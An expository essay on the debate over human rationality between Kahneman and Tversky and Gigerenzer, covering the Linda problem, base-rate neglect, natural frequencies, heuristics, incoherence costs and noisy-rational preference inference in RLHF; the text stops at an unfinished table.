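Statisticians disagree about what a probability is. For frequentists, it is the share of cases in which something happens over a long series. A roulette wheel has a probability of stopping at red, but Linda is a single case, so the concept doesn't apply to whether she is a bank teller. For subjectivists, a probability is a degree of belief, so single events can have one. They require only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. Gigerenzer pointed out that frequentism was the dominant view in statistics departments. On that view, someone who ranks "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" has broken no law of probability, because the question has nothing to do with probability. He accepted that the ranking does break the rules on a Bayesian view.

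Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. Under it, someone who gave an event a 99 per cent chance of happening and a 99 per cent chance of not happening would have made no error. They added that the conjunction rule applies even without numerical probabilities or a long series of events. For example, any particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and most people would call that statement true, not meaningless.

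Gigerenzer replied with the case of a patient who is already close to death. Someone asked whether this patient is more likely to die within a week or within a year will probably assume the choice is between the next week and the rest of the year, since the question would otherwise be pointless. "Within a week" is then a sensible answer. He thought Kahneman and Tversky had given "probable" and "and" their mathematical meanings without considering how people reading about Linda would understand them. "Probable" can also mean plausible, and in several studies between 20 and 50 per cent of people seemed to infer that the option "bank teller" meant one who was not a feminist. He also remarked that by appealing to what most people would say, Kahneman and Tversky were moving closer to Cohen than they might like.

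This reply is about the meaning of words, and experiments can test it. It doesn't answer the problem that bets pose for the claim about single events. Most students in the betting version of the Linda problem chose "feminist bank teller", although that bet can win only if a bet on "bank teller" also wins. Even a frequentist who denies that Linda has a probability has a reason to prefer "bank teller". Students who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists could defend their choice, but the results with the "whether or not" wording suggest that this reading explains only some of the errors.

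### The medical-test problem

Stanovich and West's disease problem resembles one that Ward Casscells and two colleagues put to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School in 1978. Their version had the same prevalence of one in 1,000 and the same false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and they told people to assume that they knew nothing about the person's symptoms. Samuels and colleagues report that only 18 per cent gave an answer close to 2 per cent, while 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

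The question leaves out how often the test detects the disease. If it always does, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} = \frac{0.001}{0.05095} \approx 0.02$$

In a group of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. So only 1 of the 51 positive results belongs to a sick person, which is again about 2 per cent.

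The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave Stanford undergraduates several versions of the problem. With the original wording, 12 per cent of 25 students answered correctly. When the problem described the disease and the test in counts and asked how many of the people who tested positive would have the disease, 76 per cent of 50 students got it right. In a third version, students first marked the sick people and the positive results on a grid of 100 squares, and 92 per cent of 25 answered correctly.

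Gigerenzer thought the original question had no single right answer because it didn't specify that the person was chosen at random. Real patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, and someone who starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance of disease will reach 95 per cent by Bayes' rule. But respondents were told to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms, which makes that starting point hard to justify. In the counting version, they were also told that the sample was random and that the test caught every case. According to Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby found that these additions explained less of the improvement than the change to counts.

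Counting helps because it does some of the arithmetic in advance. If $a$ is the number of sick people who test positive and $b$ is the number of healthy people who do, the answer is simply

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

These numbers already reflect how rare the disease is, because only one person in the sample of 1,000 is sick. Someone who starts from percentages has to work out both numbers by multiplying, and can easily forget the base rate. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage called such counts natural frequencies, and Gigerenzer reported that using them had roughly tripled the share of correct answers, to about half. Relative frequencies, such as "5 per cent of healthy people", did not help.

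The counts also have to come from one sample. Suppose a doctor reads that 1,000 out of 1,000 sick people tested positive in one study, and that 50 out of 1,000 healthy people did in another. If she adds these up, she gets 1,000 sick people among 1,050 positive results, or 95 per cent, which is the common wrong answer. The numbers are frequencies, but they don't reflect the base rate, because the researchers chose to study equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

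Cosmides and Tooby also suggested that evolution may have given us ways of reasoning that work on counts, because our ancestors met events one at a time and could remember that, say, 3 hunts out of 20 had succeeded, but never met a percentage. Kahneman and Tversky thought this speculative and preferred a simpler explanation, that counts make it obvious which groups lie inside which others. Some later results favour their explanation. In 2001 Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found that people did well with problems about one person's "chances" when the numbers had the same structure as natural frequencies. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports that people also reasoned better about single-event probabilities when they could handle the information on cards.

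The average benefit is much smaller than the one Cosmides and Tooby found. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help, though less so when both the probability and frequency versions of a problem come with pictures. In the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4 per cent of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies.

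Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked at how the other three-quarters go wrong. In one of their examples, 10 people in a population of 100,000 are heroin addicts, and all 10 have fresh needle marks. Of the other 99,990 people, 190 also have them, perhaps from a blood test. The chance that someone with fresh needle marks is an addict is therefore 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. But many participants converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. They may have done so out of habit, since German schools mostly teach these problems using probabilities. If so, better teaching could raise the share who succeed, but for now most people make mistakes in either format.

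### Linda, an urn and a quiz about cities

In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked people to rank statements about Linda by probability, and 91 per cent broke the conjunction rule. When he asked how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each statement, 22 per cent broke it. Gigerenzer used this result as his main evidence that the fallacy largely disappears when questions are asked in frequencies.

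Kahneman and Tversky objected that they had themselves discovered that asking in frequencies reduces errors. In 1983 they had described a health survey of 100 men and asked people how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. Only 25 per cent said the second group was larger, compared with 65 per cent when asked for percentages. Gigerenzer replied that he had cited this finding in every article they criticised, and that Kahneman and Tversky had paid it little attention. He also noted that they had not been the first to show the effect for base rates or overconfidence.

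Kahneman and Tversky think people can easily picture the men in the survey as a crowd, and so see that the older heart patients are only some of the heart patients. If so, the error should return, even with counts, when each person judges only one of the two groups and cannot compare them. They tested this by asking Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda. Of those who estimated both groups, 64 per cent obeyed the rule. Among those who estimated only one, the median was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for "bank tellers and active feminists".

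Gigerenzer denied that this broke the conjunction rule, because no student had contradicted herself. Kahneman and Tversky compared their method to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient takes both. Their argument is stronger, because there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers among the same 1,000 women. At least one group of students was therefore badly wrong about the number, and because the question was about frequencies, a frequentist has to count that as an error.

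They found a similar result with words. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median estimate for "ing" words was nearly three times as high, presumably because they come to mind more easily.

Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the engineer-lawyer problem but let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. Kahneman and Tversky had only told people briefly that the descriptions were drawn at random, which wasn't true. Gigerenzer doubted that people took this in, because we don't usually guess the jobs of people drawn at random. On television quiz shows, for example, the producers pick guests with unusual jobs. With the urn, people's answers came closer to Bayes' rule than to ignoring the base rates, but base-rate neglect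 didn't disappear. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that for all six informative descriptions the answers were still off in the direction that representativeness predicts, by about 7 to 16 percentage points.

Gigerenzer's third example was overconfidence. Psychologists ask people which of two cities is larger, and how sure they are. When people say they are 100 per cent sure, they are typically right about 80 per cent of the time. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting also asked people, after every 50 questions, how many they thought they had got right:

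| | First experiment (80 people) | Second experiment (97 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in each answer | 67% | 72% |
| Answers that were right | 52–53% | 56% |
| People's estimate of how many were right | 52% | 52% |

Gigerenzer concluded that the illusion was gone. The estimates of the total were certainly good, but they make the confidence in individual answers look worse. If $p_1$ is the probability that the first answer is right, $p_2$ the probability that the second is, and so on, the number of right answers to expect is

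$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{50}$$

An average confidence of 67 per cent therefore commits someone to expecting about 33 or 34 right answers out of 50, yet people expected 26. Subjectivists require these judgements to be consistent, so they must count the discrepancy as an error. Even if frequentists are right that confidence in one answer isn't a probability, a patient whose surgeon is "99 per cent sure" he will recover would like to know that she is right only 75 per cent of the time when she says so. Kahneman and Tversky, who gave this example, also cited a study by Ruth May in which students underestimated how many answers they had got right. They were right 72 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 81 per cent, but thought they had been right only 63 per cent of the time.

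### Is "representativeness" an explanation?

Gigerenzer thought the heuristics explained too little. Saying that people judge Jack by how much he resembles an engineer means that they consider how well the description fits an engineer and ignore how many engineers there are. The experiment found exactly that, so calling it representativeness only redescribes the finding. He added in 1996 that the heuristics also explained too much. If people give base rates too little weight, a psychologist can cite representativeness, and if they give them too much, she can say that people started from the base rate and did not move far enough from it.

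Kahneman and Tversky replied that psychologists can measure representativeness without defining it in advance. For both Tom W. and Linda, one group's rankings by resemblance had nearly matched another group's rankings by probability. Since the rankings could easily have differed, this is a good answer to the charge that representativeness merely redescribes people's judgments, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody can say when people will rely on resemblance.

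The order in which people read the descriptions affected their answers about Dick, whose description gave no clue to his job. Gigerenzer compared studies in which people were told that 30 or 70 per cent of the group were engineers. If people relied fully on these base rates, their answers for the two groups would be 40 percentage points apart. The gap was between 24 and 37 points when everyone read about Dick first, but close to zero when most people had already read about men like Jack. Gigerenzer suggested that an informative description starts people looking for clues such as hobbies, and that they keep looking for them when they get to Dick. If people judged by resemblance, there would be no reason to expect the order to matter so much.

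Gigerenzer wanted models that specify each step of a person's reasoning and predict when it will fail. He said he had never claimed that all errors vanish in frequency judgments, and that the important issue was why some do. But in 1991 he had written that frequency judgments made overconfidence and the base-rate fallacy "disappear", so Kahneman and Tversky had some reason to read him that way.

### An experiment designed by both sides

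Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, had another explanation for the students who judged only one group of women. "And" sometimes adds groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". If students read "bank tellers and active feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, a higher number than for bank tellers alone is correct. In Munich he asked people to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Almost a third of the people who read the second phrase asked what it meant.

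Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to test the question together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each person estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but can hardly mean the two groups added together. He predicted that this wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted it would not. The experiments differed in how many other categories, such as teachers, people had to judge.

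| Average estimate out of 100 | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers" | 25 | 21 | 14 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40 | 22 | 23 |

The results matched Kahneman's prediction when people judged other categories too, but otherwise matched Hertwig's, which neither of them had expected. Kahneman suggested that people think of a typical member of each category when they compare several, but read a single phrase more carefully. Hertwig noted that adding five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for the clumsy phrase, so an experimenter might create or remove the effect by choosing what else to ask about. He conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman that people sometimes override representativeness.

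The 2021 repeat by Chandrashekar and colleagues bears on Hertwig's one success, because it used no other categories and had more than twice as many people in each group. The clumsy phrase got an average estimate of 20, about the same as "bank tellers and feminists" and twice the estimate for "bank tellers". An ambiguous "and" therefore doesn't explain the effect for Linda. Asking for frequencies helps people who see both categories, because they can compare them, but it doesn't by itself stop people from judging by resemblance.

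### Described and experienced risks

People usually learn frequencies from experience rather than from reading. Kahneman and Tversky denied that learning this way eliminates base-rate neglect. In an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned after each one whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet afterwards people estimated how often each symptom went with each disease as if the diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower had described the base rates as underused rather than ignored.

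Experience can also produce the opposite of the errors people make with written problems. In 2004 Hertwig and three colleagues offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. Of those who read this description, 36 per cent took the gamble. Others had no description but could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid before making one choice that counted, and 88 per cent of them took the gamble. Across several such problems, people tended to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them, and chose as if they gave them too little when they learned from experience.

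Small samples explain much of this difference. People typically pressed each button only about seven times. The chance of seeing the gamble fail at most once in seven presses is

$$0.8^7 + 7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^6 \approx 0.58$$

So more than half of them would have seen it fail less often than one time in five, and many would never have seen it fail. These people may have reasoned well from what they saw. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed that people choose differently when risks are described to them than when they learn about them from experience, and small samples did not explain all of the difference. Written problems are therefore a poor guide to how people treat risks they have experienced, but experience can also mislead people, especially about rare disasters.

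### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer's alternative to the Standard Picture is ecological rationality, the view that a way of reasoning is rational if it suits the environment where people use it. He illustrated the idea in 1991 by changing an example from Nisbett and Ross. In their example, a buyer knows from a survey of several hundred cars that Volvos last longer than Saabs, and then hears that a neighbour's new Volvo has broken down. One more case should hardly affect his choice. In Gigerenzer's version, a parent in the jungle knows that in 100 years one child has died in the river and a dozen have died falling from trees, and then hears that a crocodile ate a neighbour's child yesterday. She would be foolish to add one death to the river's total and send her own child swimming, because crocodiles may have moved into the river, and the old record is a reliable guide only if the dangers have stayed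 the same.

In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a heuristic called take-the-best for deciding which of two things is larger, such as two German cities:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it.
2. If you have heard of both, consider the most reliable clue.
3. If the clue favours one city, choose that city and ignore everything else.
4. If it doesn't, go on to the next clue, and guess if you run out.

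The reliability of a clue is the share of pairs it gets right, out of all the pairs in which it favours one city. Having a football team in the top division is a good clue. In Gigerenzer's figures for German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, it picked the larger city more than 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a person ranks three clues in this order:

| Clue | Dortmund | Wiesbaden |
|---|---|---|
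| National capital | No | No |
| Top-division football team | Yes | No |
| State capital | No | Yes |

The first clue doesn't help. The second favours Dortmund, so she chooses it without considering the third. She is right, as Dortmund has about twice as many people as the other city. The same rule would make her choose Leverkusen over Wiesbaden because of Leverkusen's football team, although Wiesbaden has more people.

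Ignoring later clues doesn't change the choice if each clue matters more than all the later ones put together. If three clues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a city with only the first scores 4 and a city with only the other two scores 3, so adding up the weights picks the same city as stopping at the first clue. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second city would win by 5 to 4, and stopping at the first clue would pick the wrong one. Whether take-the-best is a good rule therefore depends on how useful the clues are relative to each other in a particular environment.

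Ignoring clues can even improve accuracy. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue, on 20 sets of real data. On the data used to set up the two methods, regression got 77 per cent of pairs right and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new data, take-the-best got 71 per cent right and regression 68 per cent. When there are few examples, regression also fits accidental patterns that don't recur.

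These results show that a simple rule can rival a complicated one, but not that people use the rule, or that they use it only where it works. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, agrees with Gigerenzer that we should judge reasoning by how well it serves people's goals. But he collects evidence that people often fail by that standard too, for example when they assess their own abilities, and finds the more optimistic claims about human rationality unsupported. In the medical-test problem, a doctor who tells a patient with a positive result that her chance of being ill is 95 per cent, when it is 2 per cent, has made an error in probability. The answer also fails to serve the patient's goal, which is to find out how likely she is to be ill.

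## How much do the two psychological camps really disagree?

Both psychological camps would call the doctor's answer of 95 per cent a mistake. Samuels and colleagues argued in 2002 that the camps agree about nearly everything that bears on how rational people are. They took one camp to be the heuristics-and-biases programme and the other to be the evolutionary psychologists, among whom they counted Gigerenzer as well as Cosmides and Tooby.

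### Core claims and rhetoric

They sorted each camp's statements into core claims and rhetorical flourishes. A core claim is central to the camp's research, has at least plausible support from its experiments, and is one its members still make when they are being careful.

| | Heuristics and biases | Evolutionary psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Core claim about answers | On many problems of probability, people's answers regularly break the norms | On many such problems, people's answers do not break the norms |
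| Core claim about causes | Many wrong answers come from heuristics such as representativeness | Many right answers come from mechanisms that natural selection shaped for the kind of information our ancestors met |
| Rhetoric | Untrained people have only faulty heuristics to reason with | Selection gave us "elegant machines", so nobody need worry about systematic irrationality |

The two camps' rhetoric conflicts, but their core claims are compatible, because people can get many problems wrong and many others right. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky suggested that Gigerenzer had overstated his case by "omitting relevant quantifiers", words like "many" and "often". Samuels and colleagues found the same habit in Kahneman and Tversky, who wrote in 1973 that people rely on a few heuristics but did not say whether people do so always or only sometimes.

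The word "many" is vague, though. Someone who thinks people get nine problems in ten wrong can accept all four core claims, and so can someone who thinks they get one in ten wrong. The sorting shows that the camps' careful statements are compatible, but the camps might still give different estimates of how well people reason. Neither has offered such an estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since there is no list of all the problems people reason about.

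### What is being judged, and by what standard?

Samuels and colleagues then looked for any disagreement that the sorting had missed. A psychologist might be judging people's answers or the mental mechanisms that produce them, and might be using any of four standards. One is the Standard Picture, with its rules of logic and probability. Two others measure how often a mechanism gets things right, one with the information it meets today and the other with the information that natural selection shaped it to handle. The fourth is whether a mechanism is the best possible under constraints such as limited time and memory. A mechanism can meet this standard and still make systematic errors, just as even the best possible eye would be subject to some illusions.

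| Standard | Answers | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and probability | Both camps accept that many are right and many wrong | Both can accept that some follow the rules and some do not |
| Accuracy today | Both accept that many are accurate and many are not | Both can accept that some are accurate and some are not |
| Accuracy in the setting they evolved for | Evolutionary psychologists think they tend to be accurate; the other camp has no stated view | The same |
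| Best possible under constraints | Does not apply | Evolutionary psychologists think some are; the other camp need not deny it |

The least obvious point of agreement is that some of the mechanisms follow probability theory and others don't. Cosmides and Tooby think some do, but only when the information comes as counts. Samuels and colleagues compare such a mechanism to a pocket calculator, which is reliable with ordinary digits but has no keys for Roman numerals. But a calculator gives no answer to a sum in Roman numerals, whereas people who read percentages do give answers, and these tend to be wrong in the same direction. Some other mechanism must produce those answers, and it must follow bad rules. The heuristics-and-biases programme claims the same, and its members have never denied that people also have good mechanisms.

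Elsewhere in the table, the two camps appear to agree only because one of them did not address the question. Kahneman and Tversky did not study how accurately people reason in the conditions in which their minds evolved. They therefore took no position that evolutionary psychologists could dispute, but they might have disagreed with them if asked.

### Can reasoning improve if nothing was wrong with it?

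The best argument that the two camps can be reconciled starts from Gigerenzer's own work. He and Hoffrage called their 1995 paper on frequencies "How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction". If people reason better with frequencies, they must have reasoned worse without them. As Samuels and colleagues put it, "If it ain't broken you can't fix it." Gigerenzer also measured the improvement by Bayes' rule, the same standard Kahneman and Tversky had used to measure the errors.

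The argument is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that probability theory does not apply to single events. If a question about one patient's probability of disease is meaningless, nobody can have answered it wrongly, and a faithful translation of it into counts would be meaningless too. A meaningless question should also baffle people. Nobody knows how to answer "Is Linda taller than?", and it would be astonishing if nearly everyone replied "Yes". Yet people readily say how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller, and their answers show a clear pattern.

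Gigerenzer could reply that the experimenter had improved the question rather than people's reasoning. If a teacher corrects a misprint in an exam and the marks go up, the pupils need not have been reasoning badly before. This may be true of some people who took "probable" to mean "plausible" in the Linda problem, but it does not fit his work with doctors. Gigerenzer reports that he has taught about 1,000 gynaecologists, and that about 80 per cent of them could not work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After an hour's training with counts, almost all of them could. He evidently thinks they had been making a mistake that matters to patients.

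Samuels and colleagues admitted that the camps still disagree about whether problems like the one about engineers and lawyers have a single right answer, whether "representativeness" explains anything, and what "probability" means.

### What is in the glass?

Gigerenzer replied in 2024 that the three philosophers had missed the point, because the two camps differ in more than emphasis. They disagree, he argued, about what counts as good reasoning as well as how rational people are.

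His case rests on a distinction drawn by the statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard axioms. In a "small world", a person knows every possible future state and every consequence of her actions. Roulette is a small world. Launching a new product is not, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. In other cases, the person knows all the possibilities but cannot compute the best choice. A traveller who wants the shortest round trip through $n$ towns has

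$$\frac{(n-1)!}{2}$$

routes to compare, which for 61 towns is more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. In Gigerenzer's view, heuristics are the proper tools for such problems, not a second-best substitute for calculation.

This is a real disagreement about norms, but it has little to do with the most famous experiments. The Linda problem and the medical-test problem involve no unforeseeable events and only short calculations. Gigerenzer objects to their ambiguous words and missing assumptions, but he accepts that Bayes' rule works well in a stable world. The philosophers' peace proposal is therefore more convincing for these experiments than for decisions such as how much capital a bank should hold, where Gigerenzer thinks a simple rule can beat a complicated model.

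Sturm largely sides with Gigerenzer. He told Polonioli that the three philosophers had never asked what rationality is or which standards of reasoning are right, and that they were wrong to count Gigerenzer as an evolutionary psychologist. He accepts that people make errors, but he wants philosophers to stop citing the Linda problem as if its interpretation were settled. He also said that Michael Bishop, one of the three, had told him he no longer held the same views.

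Sosis and Bishop's review *Rationality* (2013) gives Bishop's later position, which is roughly that reasoning is rational if it comes from mental mechanisms that tend to produce true beliefs. Breaking a rule of logic or probability is often good evidence that a mechanism is unreliable, but it is not what makes the reasoning bad. A nineteenth-century physicist could reasonably have been confident of both Newton's laws and the observations of Mercury's orbit, even though the two conflicted. Judging reasoning by its results brings Bishop closer to Gigerenzer than to the Standard Picture.

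The psychologist Keith Stanovich, who calls the dispute the "great rationality debate", divides the parties differently. His Meliorists think people reason worse than they could and want to help them improve. His Panglossians, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, think people already reason about as well as they should, and they look for the fault in the experiment. Cohen fits the Panglossian description well. Gigerenzer fits it when he writes about the Linda problem, but not when he teaches gynaecologists.

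In 2009 a journalist for *Nature* asked several researchers whether the public can learn to judge risks. The economist Richard Thaler, co-author of *Nudge*, said that "our ability to de-bias people is quite limited", and Kahneman said that changing an intuition takes an enormous amount of practice. Thaler would instead arrange people's options so that they tend to make good choices. Gigerenzer is more hopeful about training and would rather teach people. He cites a 2022 analysis that, after allowing for unpublished failures, found no evidence that such nudges work.

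### Kahneman's second thoughts

Herfeld's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman*, published in December 2025, is an interview recorded ten years before Kahneman's death in 2024. In it, he described the rationality of economic theory as coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another. He called this kind of rationality "very largely irrelevant to human affairs". He thought it demands too much, because no finite mind could be fully coherent, and also permits too much, because a man who chooses to become an addict can count as rational even if he will bitterly regret it. Kahneman preferred to ask whether a decision is *reasonable*, which depends partly on how the person will look back on it. He admitted that he could not define the word well.

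Kahneman added that he and Tversky "never changed our mind" about the appeal of utility theory as an ideal. He kept it as the norm but doubted that it mattered much, while Gigerenzer denies that it is the norm for most important decisions. Both would look at how a decision turns out for the person who makes it, though Kahneman was thinking of regret and Gigerenzer of success in the world.

Gigerenzer published an assessment of Kahneman's legacy in 2025. Its closing passage, which the economist Alvin Roth quotes in *Danny Kahneman remembered by Gerd Gigerenzer* (2026) on his blog Market Design, suggests that Kahneman's most important legacy may be "adversarial collaboration", or working with one's critics. Hortal concluded in the same year that neither camp rejects the other's standard outright, and that they disagree about which should take precedence.

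### Does incoherence cost anything?

If breaking a norm of coherence regularly left people poorer or sicker, Gigerenzer would have a reason to care about it too. The money pump is the traditional argument that it would. Suppose Davidson's tenant, whose preferences among three houses ran in a circle, starts in the small house and will pay $10 for any move she prefers. She moves to the medium house, then to the large one, and then back to the small one. She has paid $30 to end up where she began, and the same preferences would lead her to do it again.

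In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched for real victims of money pumps. They found 107 articles on the subject but no case of a person being continually exploited in this way. That is good evidence that money pumps are not a common hazard, but it does not refute the argument as philosophers use it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* claims only that people with such preferences would lose money "in some possible situation". Preferences can be flawed in this sense even if nobody ever exploits them, but anyone deciding whether correcting them is worth the effort needs to know how often such exploitation happens.

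Arkes and colleagues also looked at preference reversals. Many people would rather have a lottery ticket with a good chance of a small prize than one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. Say a woman prices the safer ticket at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer ticket, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3. She has no ticket and has lost $2. Of the 1,036 articles the search found, only four tested whether people lose money like this. In one of them, a third of choices showed a reversal at first, but the share halved after three rounds of this trading and fell below 5 per cent after nine.

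These four experiments show that incoherence can cost people money, and that they soon stop when it does. But the trader took their money immediately every time, which made their mistakes unusually easy to learn from. In another study, which used real money but no such trader, reversals did not become rarer over six rounds. Choosing a pension or a cancer treatment is more like this study, because people rarely make such choices and may not learn for years whether they chose badly.

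To check that they had missed nothing, Arkes and colleagues asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people less rich, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study of hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule, much like the bets on Linda. They cautioned that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless, since most researchers had never measured the harm.

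Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does, is coherent. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar belief in the South African government led to about 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that HIV does cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does not, is incoherent but much closer to the truth.

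Incoherence does guarantee some inaccuracy, but perhaps very little. Suppose a person gives a claim the probability $x$ and its denial the probability $y$, when the evidence supports $p$ and $1-p$. Her two errors must then satisfy

$$|x-p| + |y-(1-p)| \ge |x+y-1|$$

In the HIV example, the right-hand side is only 0.009. For Kahneman and Tversky's imaginary person, who is 99 per cent sure of an event and of its opposite, it is 0.98, so at least one of the two beliefs is badly wrong. How often people are incoherent is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on how large the inconsistency is and what they do because of it.

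Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested whether coherent beliefs are also accurate by asking 125 academics, almost all economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer. How well a person's estimates fitted together by Bayes' rule did not correlate with how close they were to the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Berg and colleagues took this to suggest that consistency may be relatively unimportant in such decisions. But the men's beliefs did not explain whether they had taken the test. If the men were not acting on their beliefs, more consistent or accurate beliefs would not have helped them, so the study cannot show that inconsistency is harmless to people who do act on their beliefs.

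Other researchers have linked poor reasoning to worse lives. In 2005 Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff found that young people who did badly on a set of judgment and decision problems took more harmful risks. Two years later, with Wändi Bruine de Bruin, they gave adults seven such tasks, including ones on framing and the consistency of probability judgments. People with higher scores reported fewer bad outcomes that poor decisions can cause, such as missed flights and bounced cheques. The link remained after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and social background.

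This is the best evidence that the errors matter, but it does not isolate the effect of incoherence. The tasks also measured other things, such as how well people knew the limits of their own knowledge, and orderly people might both answer carefully and catch their flights. Arkes and colleagues knew of the 2005 study but set it aside because it did not connect a particular inconsistency to a loss in the same area of life. That is a fair reason to deny that the study proves their opponents right, but the study still makes it harder to believe that the errors occur only in the laboratory.

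Sometimes it is unclear whether a person has been incoherent at all. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A basket of fruit goes round at a dinner party, and when it reaches a polite guest it holds one apple. He takes nothing, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. His preference between an apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, under which adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others. A defender of the rule can reply that taking the *last* apple is a different option from taking one of two. But an observer can draw that distinction only if he already knows that the guest cares about manners, and he cannot learn that from the guest's choices alone.

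## What happens when values are inferred as if people planned rationally?

A hidden desire, such as a dinner guest's wish to be polite, can make sense of almost any choice. The man who drove across town for cheaper petrol, for example, may have wanted an hour alone. This is why Thagard and Nisbett thought the case for charity was stronger for choices than for inferences. You can judge an inference by checking whether the rule is sound and the information reliable. But many beliefs and desires lie behind every act, and nobody can rule out all the ones that might justify it.

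Thagard and Nisbett still thought such defences could be strained. When people bet badly in experiments, critics often said they were playing for amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett accepted that this might be true but wanted independent evidence for it. They thought that always assuming some such motive would protect decision theory more than any theory should be protected.

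Economists and programmers can't look for independent evidence about every purchase or click, so they usually assume a model of how people plan and then work out what those people must value.

### From choices to values

Inverse planning means working back from a person's actions to the goals that would explain them. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have long used a similar approach called revealed preference. The simplest version assumes that people always choose the best available option, so it has to treat every mistake as a preference.

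Most researchers now use a noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

$P(a)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $a$, $U(a)$ is its value to her, and the sum covers all her options. The number β says how reliably she chooses the better one. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best. With only two options, the formula reduces to

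$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,[U(a)-U(b)]$$

An observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting choices. If he also assumes a value for β, he can work out how much more she values one option than the other.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) points out one clearly realistic feature of the model, which is that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. But the model's explanation for these mistakes is strange. A person who fitted the formula perfectly would sometimes choose a worse option even though, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, she would have to know exactly how good each option was.

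The formula is in wide use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to people who show a robot what to do, people who compare two of its actions, and people who decide whether to switch it off. It also helps to train language models. People see two answers to the same question and say which is better, and developers use the formula to fit a "reward model" that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, explain that developers typically give β one fixed value for everybody and every comparison. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

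### The doughnut and the salad

A woman stops at the same shop every day and buys a doughnut rather than a salad 7 times in 10. The natural logarithm of those odds, 7 to 3, is about 0.85. What is the doughnut worth to her, compared with the salad?

| Model of the shopper | β | Temptation | Doughnut's value minus salad's | Predicted share of doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
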